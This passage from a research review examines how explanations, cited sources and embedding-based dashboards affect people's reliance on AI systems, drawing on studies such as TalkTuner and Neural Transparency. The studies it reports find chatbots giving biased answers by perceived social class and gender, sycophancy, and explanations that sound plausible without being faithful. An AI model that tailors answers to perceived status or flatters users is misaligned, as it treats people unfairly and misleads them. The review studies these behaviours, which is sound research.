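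In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and transparency no longer did any harm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some people that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings again corrected it less than people who didn't. With the warning, there was no significant difference between the two groups, and people corrected the model more overall.

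The warning is a simple remedy, but someone has to know which cases are unusual. A three-bathroom apartment for one person is easy to recognise as unusual, while the puzzling patient in the previous section is much harder.

### Trust and reliance

The experiments on apartments measured what people did, while many other studies ask people how much they trust a system. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. When a system's answers are either right or wrong, appropriate reliance means accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one.

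More trust in a system does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user decides which to accept.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Good decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 68 |

With explanations, the user accepts 84 answers instead of 70 and would probably report more trust, but makes slightly worse decisions. Researchers can't tell from a trust rating whether this has happened or the user has learned to recognise right answers.

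When a system gives an estimate, such as a number of days, neither side is likely to be exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the system with the user. Reliance is appropriate if the user relies on the system when its estimate is better than the user's own, or doesn't when it is worse. To measure how far people rely on an estimate, they use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{u_2 - u_1}{m - u_1}$$

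Here $u_1$ is the user's first estimate, $m$ is the model's, and $u_2$ is the user's final estimate. If a clinician first says 200 days, the model predicts 210, and the clinician settles on 206, the weight is 0.6.

In one study, nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and an explanation. The model compares parts of a new image with parts of images from its training, so its explanations can resemble those a clinician might give, such as that this foetus looks like one seen before at 30 weeks.

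| | Alone | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in own estimate, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The predictions clearly helped. The explanations significantly increased participants' confidence, but no other change from the second column to the third was significant. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The task was also unfamiliar to the clinicians, who normally take measurements instead of judging age by eye. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by relying on it more.

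Individual participants differed widely from the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some people's estimates got worse. Those who later called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, but nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

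Other medical studies have had better results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. In one of these, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

A language model usually adds supporting details to its answer without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details an explanation. The details give reasons for the answer, but may not describe how the model reached it.

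Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They showed participants answers that they had prepared with real chatbots in 2024 but attributed to an imaginary language model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

The first two columns of figures below show how often people's final answers were correct. The other two combine these rates, first for a system that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and then for one that is right 90% of the time.

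| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall, if right 50% of the time | Overall, if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong, which increased over-reliance. They also made people more confident in wrong answers. Sources, by contrast, increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

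The usual warning about over-reliance applies less to the system in the last column, which is right 90% of the time. It makes few errors for users to catch, so under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance, and explanations help on balance even though they make the remaining errors more persuasive. This projection assumes that people would treat a better system's answers in the same way, which they might not. When the stakes are high, showing sources without an explanation might still be better.

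Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The inconsistencies arose by chance and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

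Later experiments are more favourable to explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants who saw only the system's prediction got 48.5% right, and those who also saw an explanation by a language model got 72.5%. Explanations by experts raised the score only to 55.5%, and showing the system's probabilities did not raise it at all. People also rated the language model's explanations highest for trust and clarity, so in this case ratings matched performance. Even with these explanations, people recovered from fewer than half of the system's wrong answers.

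*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could also consult evidence, and often used it to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Those who said they relied less on the system used the evidence more, while those who said they relied on it more used the explanations more.

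Making people more cautious is easier than making them more discerning. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, reduced over-reliance. These measures often took people more time, and they did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. Over-reliance could fall without appropriate reliance improving if people rejected right answers along with wrong ones.

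### Displays drawn from embeddings

TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard, was one of the first systems to show ordinary users information drawn from a language model's embeddings. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). They trained linear probes on Llama 2 to detect the user's age, gender, education and social class. To estimate each attribute, the program adds an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and applies the probe to the contextualised embedding of that sentence's last token. The dashboard displays the result beside the chat and updates it as the conversation goes on.

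Users can also change the reading. If someone sets the gender to male, the program adds a vector for "male" to the embeddings in ten of the model's layers and generates a new answer. In a test on 30 questions for each attribute, another language model correctly identified the researchers' setting from the answers at least 93% of the time.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often about men (70.4%) than about women (58.6%). Its mistakes could still show users what the chatbot was assuming about them. One man noticed that the dashboard listed him as a woman and that the chatbot was recommending dresses.

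Nearly half the participants found biased answers, often by changing a setting to see what would happen. When one participant set his social class to low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Some women got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. They probably would not have learned this about the system from an ordinary chat window.

The dashboard's effect on trust is less clearly good. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly, but a chatbot can identify someone's age and still give poor travel advice. The study did not measure whether people made better decisions, and it had no separate control group without the dashboard.

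Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, displayed what the model's embeddings indicated about the chatbot instead of the user. They had a small open model answer questions while following instructions to be empathetic, and again while following instructions to be the opposite. Subtracting the average embedding of the second set of answers from that of the first gives a direction $b$ for empathy. If a user writes new instructions for a chatbot, and $a$ is the embedding of their last token, the empathy score is

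$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{|b|}$$

They calculated eight such scores, including ones for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and displayed them as a circular chart.

Eighty people each designed a chatbot for emotional support, and 42 of them saw a chart of its scores on traits such as honesty, empathy and sycophancy. Before seeing any scores, people tended to expect more honesty, more empathy and less sycophancy than the scores indicated, which suggests they had something useful to learn. Participants with the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, and they trusted their chatbot more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13). But they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unwanted behaviour.

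Even the result on trust is weak. The group with the chart had given slightly higher trust ratings before using it, and the change in trust during the study did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust after the chat was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance, at p = 0.042. If the ten comparisons were independent and the chart had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40%.

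The same researchers had more success with a chart that changes during the conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, assigned 246 people to three groups. One saw no chart, one saw a fixed chart based on the chatbot's instructions, and one saw a chart that updated after every message and drew attention to the trait that had changed most. After chatting for ten minutes, participants rated the chatbot on six traits. The researchers measured how far each person's ratings $r_t$ were from the scores $s_t$:

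$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} (r_t - s_t)^2}$$

People with either chart came about a third of a standard deviation closer to the scores than people without one. The updating chart did better than the fixed one by a similar amount. The charts also reduced overconfidence.

People were estimating the scores behind the chart, so those who had seen these numbers may have done better partly because they remembered them. Some independent evidence supports the scores, which closely tracked how empathetic or toxic the model was instructed to be. But in simulated conversations with the standard assistant, messages designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, whereas messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66. A stronger test would be to have people predict something outside the chart, such as whether the chatbot will agree with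 a false statement.

*Find By Idea* (Martens, 2025), a master's thesis, describes a tool from Hasselt University that uses embeddings without displaying anything about them. Martens trained a version of Llama on a small set of questions and answers. When a user asks something, the tool shows the three training examples whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the conversation's vector. Participants answered six questions without the tool and six with it. Each set included one question for which the training data contained two conflicting answers. A significant number of participants trusted the model less when the tool showed them the conflict.

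This reaction is sensible and requires no knowledge of vectors. But Martens measured ratings of trust, not whether people rejected wrong answers. Martens also acknowledges that the retrieved examples don't explain the answer. They are similar to the conversation, but the model may have relied on something else in its training. The search covered only the added questions and answers because Llama's original training data exceeds four terabytes.

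### Tools for analysts

Analysts typically use visual tools for embeddings to find patterns that they can then test. For instance, Sevastjanova and colleagues used visual analytics to examine which words' vectors vary most in BERT. A tool that works well for this purpose may be useless to someone who only wants to know whether to accept an answer.

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they investigated errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Participants used a tool that broke each image's embedding into features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features by their contribution to the result. In one task, changing the person in a picture from a man to a woman shifted CLIP's answer towards a lower-status job. Participants could turn down a feature such as "woman" and see whether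 the answer changed.

All eight participants identified the gender bias, and six based their trust on how the model responded to such changes, not only on whether an explanation sounded plausible. However, all eight also corrected both faults in the study, including some who had not identified the fault or the feature responsible. Users can apparently try out features until the answer looks right without understanding the problem. Practice may also have contributed, because participants always examined the explanations before they could change anything.

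Labarta and colleagues found only two earlier studies that measured how people respond to tools for changing a model's features or embeddings. In one, 12 people answered questions mainly about the usability of a tool for exploring a language model's features. In the other, 190 people reported whether they could detect a change in the emotion of a model's text. Neither study tested whether people made better decisions.

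Benabdallah (2026), in *Interpretative Interfaces*, wants to give non-experts something closer to the analyst's tools. Users would select a token, follow its contextualised embedding through GPT-2's layers as a path on a flat map, and add margin notes. Benabdallah argues that people learn more by handling a system than by having it explained to them. TalkTuner gives this some support, since participants discovered biases by changing the settings. But Benabdallah's design is at an early stage, and no users have tested it.

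One common way to draw a flat map of embeddings keeps only the two directions in which the vectors vary most. In some of the layers that Holmström and colleagues examined, such a map would not show which language each text was in, and users would see no sign that this information was missing.

### Why explanations help in some cases and not in others

Checking a system's answers takes effort, and many people don't do it. In the experiment with Theta, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but did not click. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on each question. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may simply have been better at the task. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who make less effort judge an explanation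 by superficial qualities such as fluency, and language models write very fluently.

More information can make this worse, as the experiments on apartments showed. This is partly why Karny and colleagues limited their second chart to six traits. A contextualised embedding with thousands of entries could give users far more numbers than any apartment model, so designers have to choose what to leave out, and users have to trust that choice.

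An explanation may also be plausible without being faithful. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its explanations described at least partly accurately how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or sources. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this. Users who know less about language models may therefore be less likely to suspect a misleading explanation, and so need more protection from it. Dashboards like TalkTuner don't rely on the model's own account, but users can't check whether a probe or a score is faithful either.

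Even an unfaithful explanation can help someone check the answer. This may be why explanations helped so much on the LSAT. Its logic questions usually contain all the information needed to answer them, so a reader can check each step of the argument. An explanation of a fact about South America consists of more facts that the reader doesn't know. The exception was the explanation with the two population figures, which anyone could check by dividing.

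*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Valerie Chen and colleagues, one with tables of data and one with text. In both, people performed better when shown similar past cases, but not when shown which parts of the input had influenced the system. Highlighting those parts shows people where to look but gives them nothing to compare the new case with. In interviews for *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants said that they relied on an answer when they could inspect the data behind it, and did extra checks when a chatbot's reasoning was unclear.

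### From simple models to current ones

Several of these results come from systems much simpler than a language model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear regression, and Valerie Chen and colleagues used a set of decision trees and a classifier that ignores word order. Researchers could display everything the regression did, which nobody can do for a language model. The apartment experiments therefore can't show how people would react to a partial view of a language model, but they do show that people can understand how a system works and still miss its mistakes. This is a fact about people's attention, so it probably applies to newer systems too.

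The experiment with Theta is closer to current use, but its answers date from 2024 and the researchers deliberately made half of them wrong. Current models make fewer factual errors, so the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance has changed. They may also contradict themselves less often, which would remove one of the few signs of error that users noticed unprompted. The effect of sources depends on their quality. Those in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor ones could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

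The technical figures for displays drawn from embeddings are the least likely to last. TalkTuner's 78% accuracy comes from one set of probes on one model from 2023, and the charts by Karny and colleagues used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each new model would need new probes and new tests. These displays also require access to the model's internal vectors, so for most commercial chatbots, only the company that runs the chatbot could provide one.

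None of the experiments on these displays gave people answers that were definitely right or wrong and counted which ones they accepted, though Kim and colleagues did this for explanations and sources. A similar experiment could give one group warnings from a probe on the model's embeddings, another group warnings based on whether the model gives the same answer to reworded questions, and a third group no warnings. It would show whether a signal from inside the model helps people reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones.
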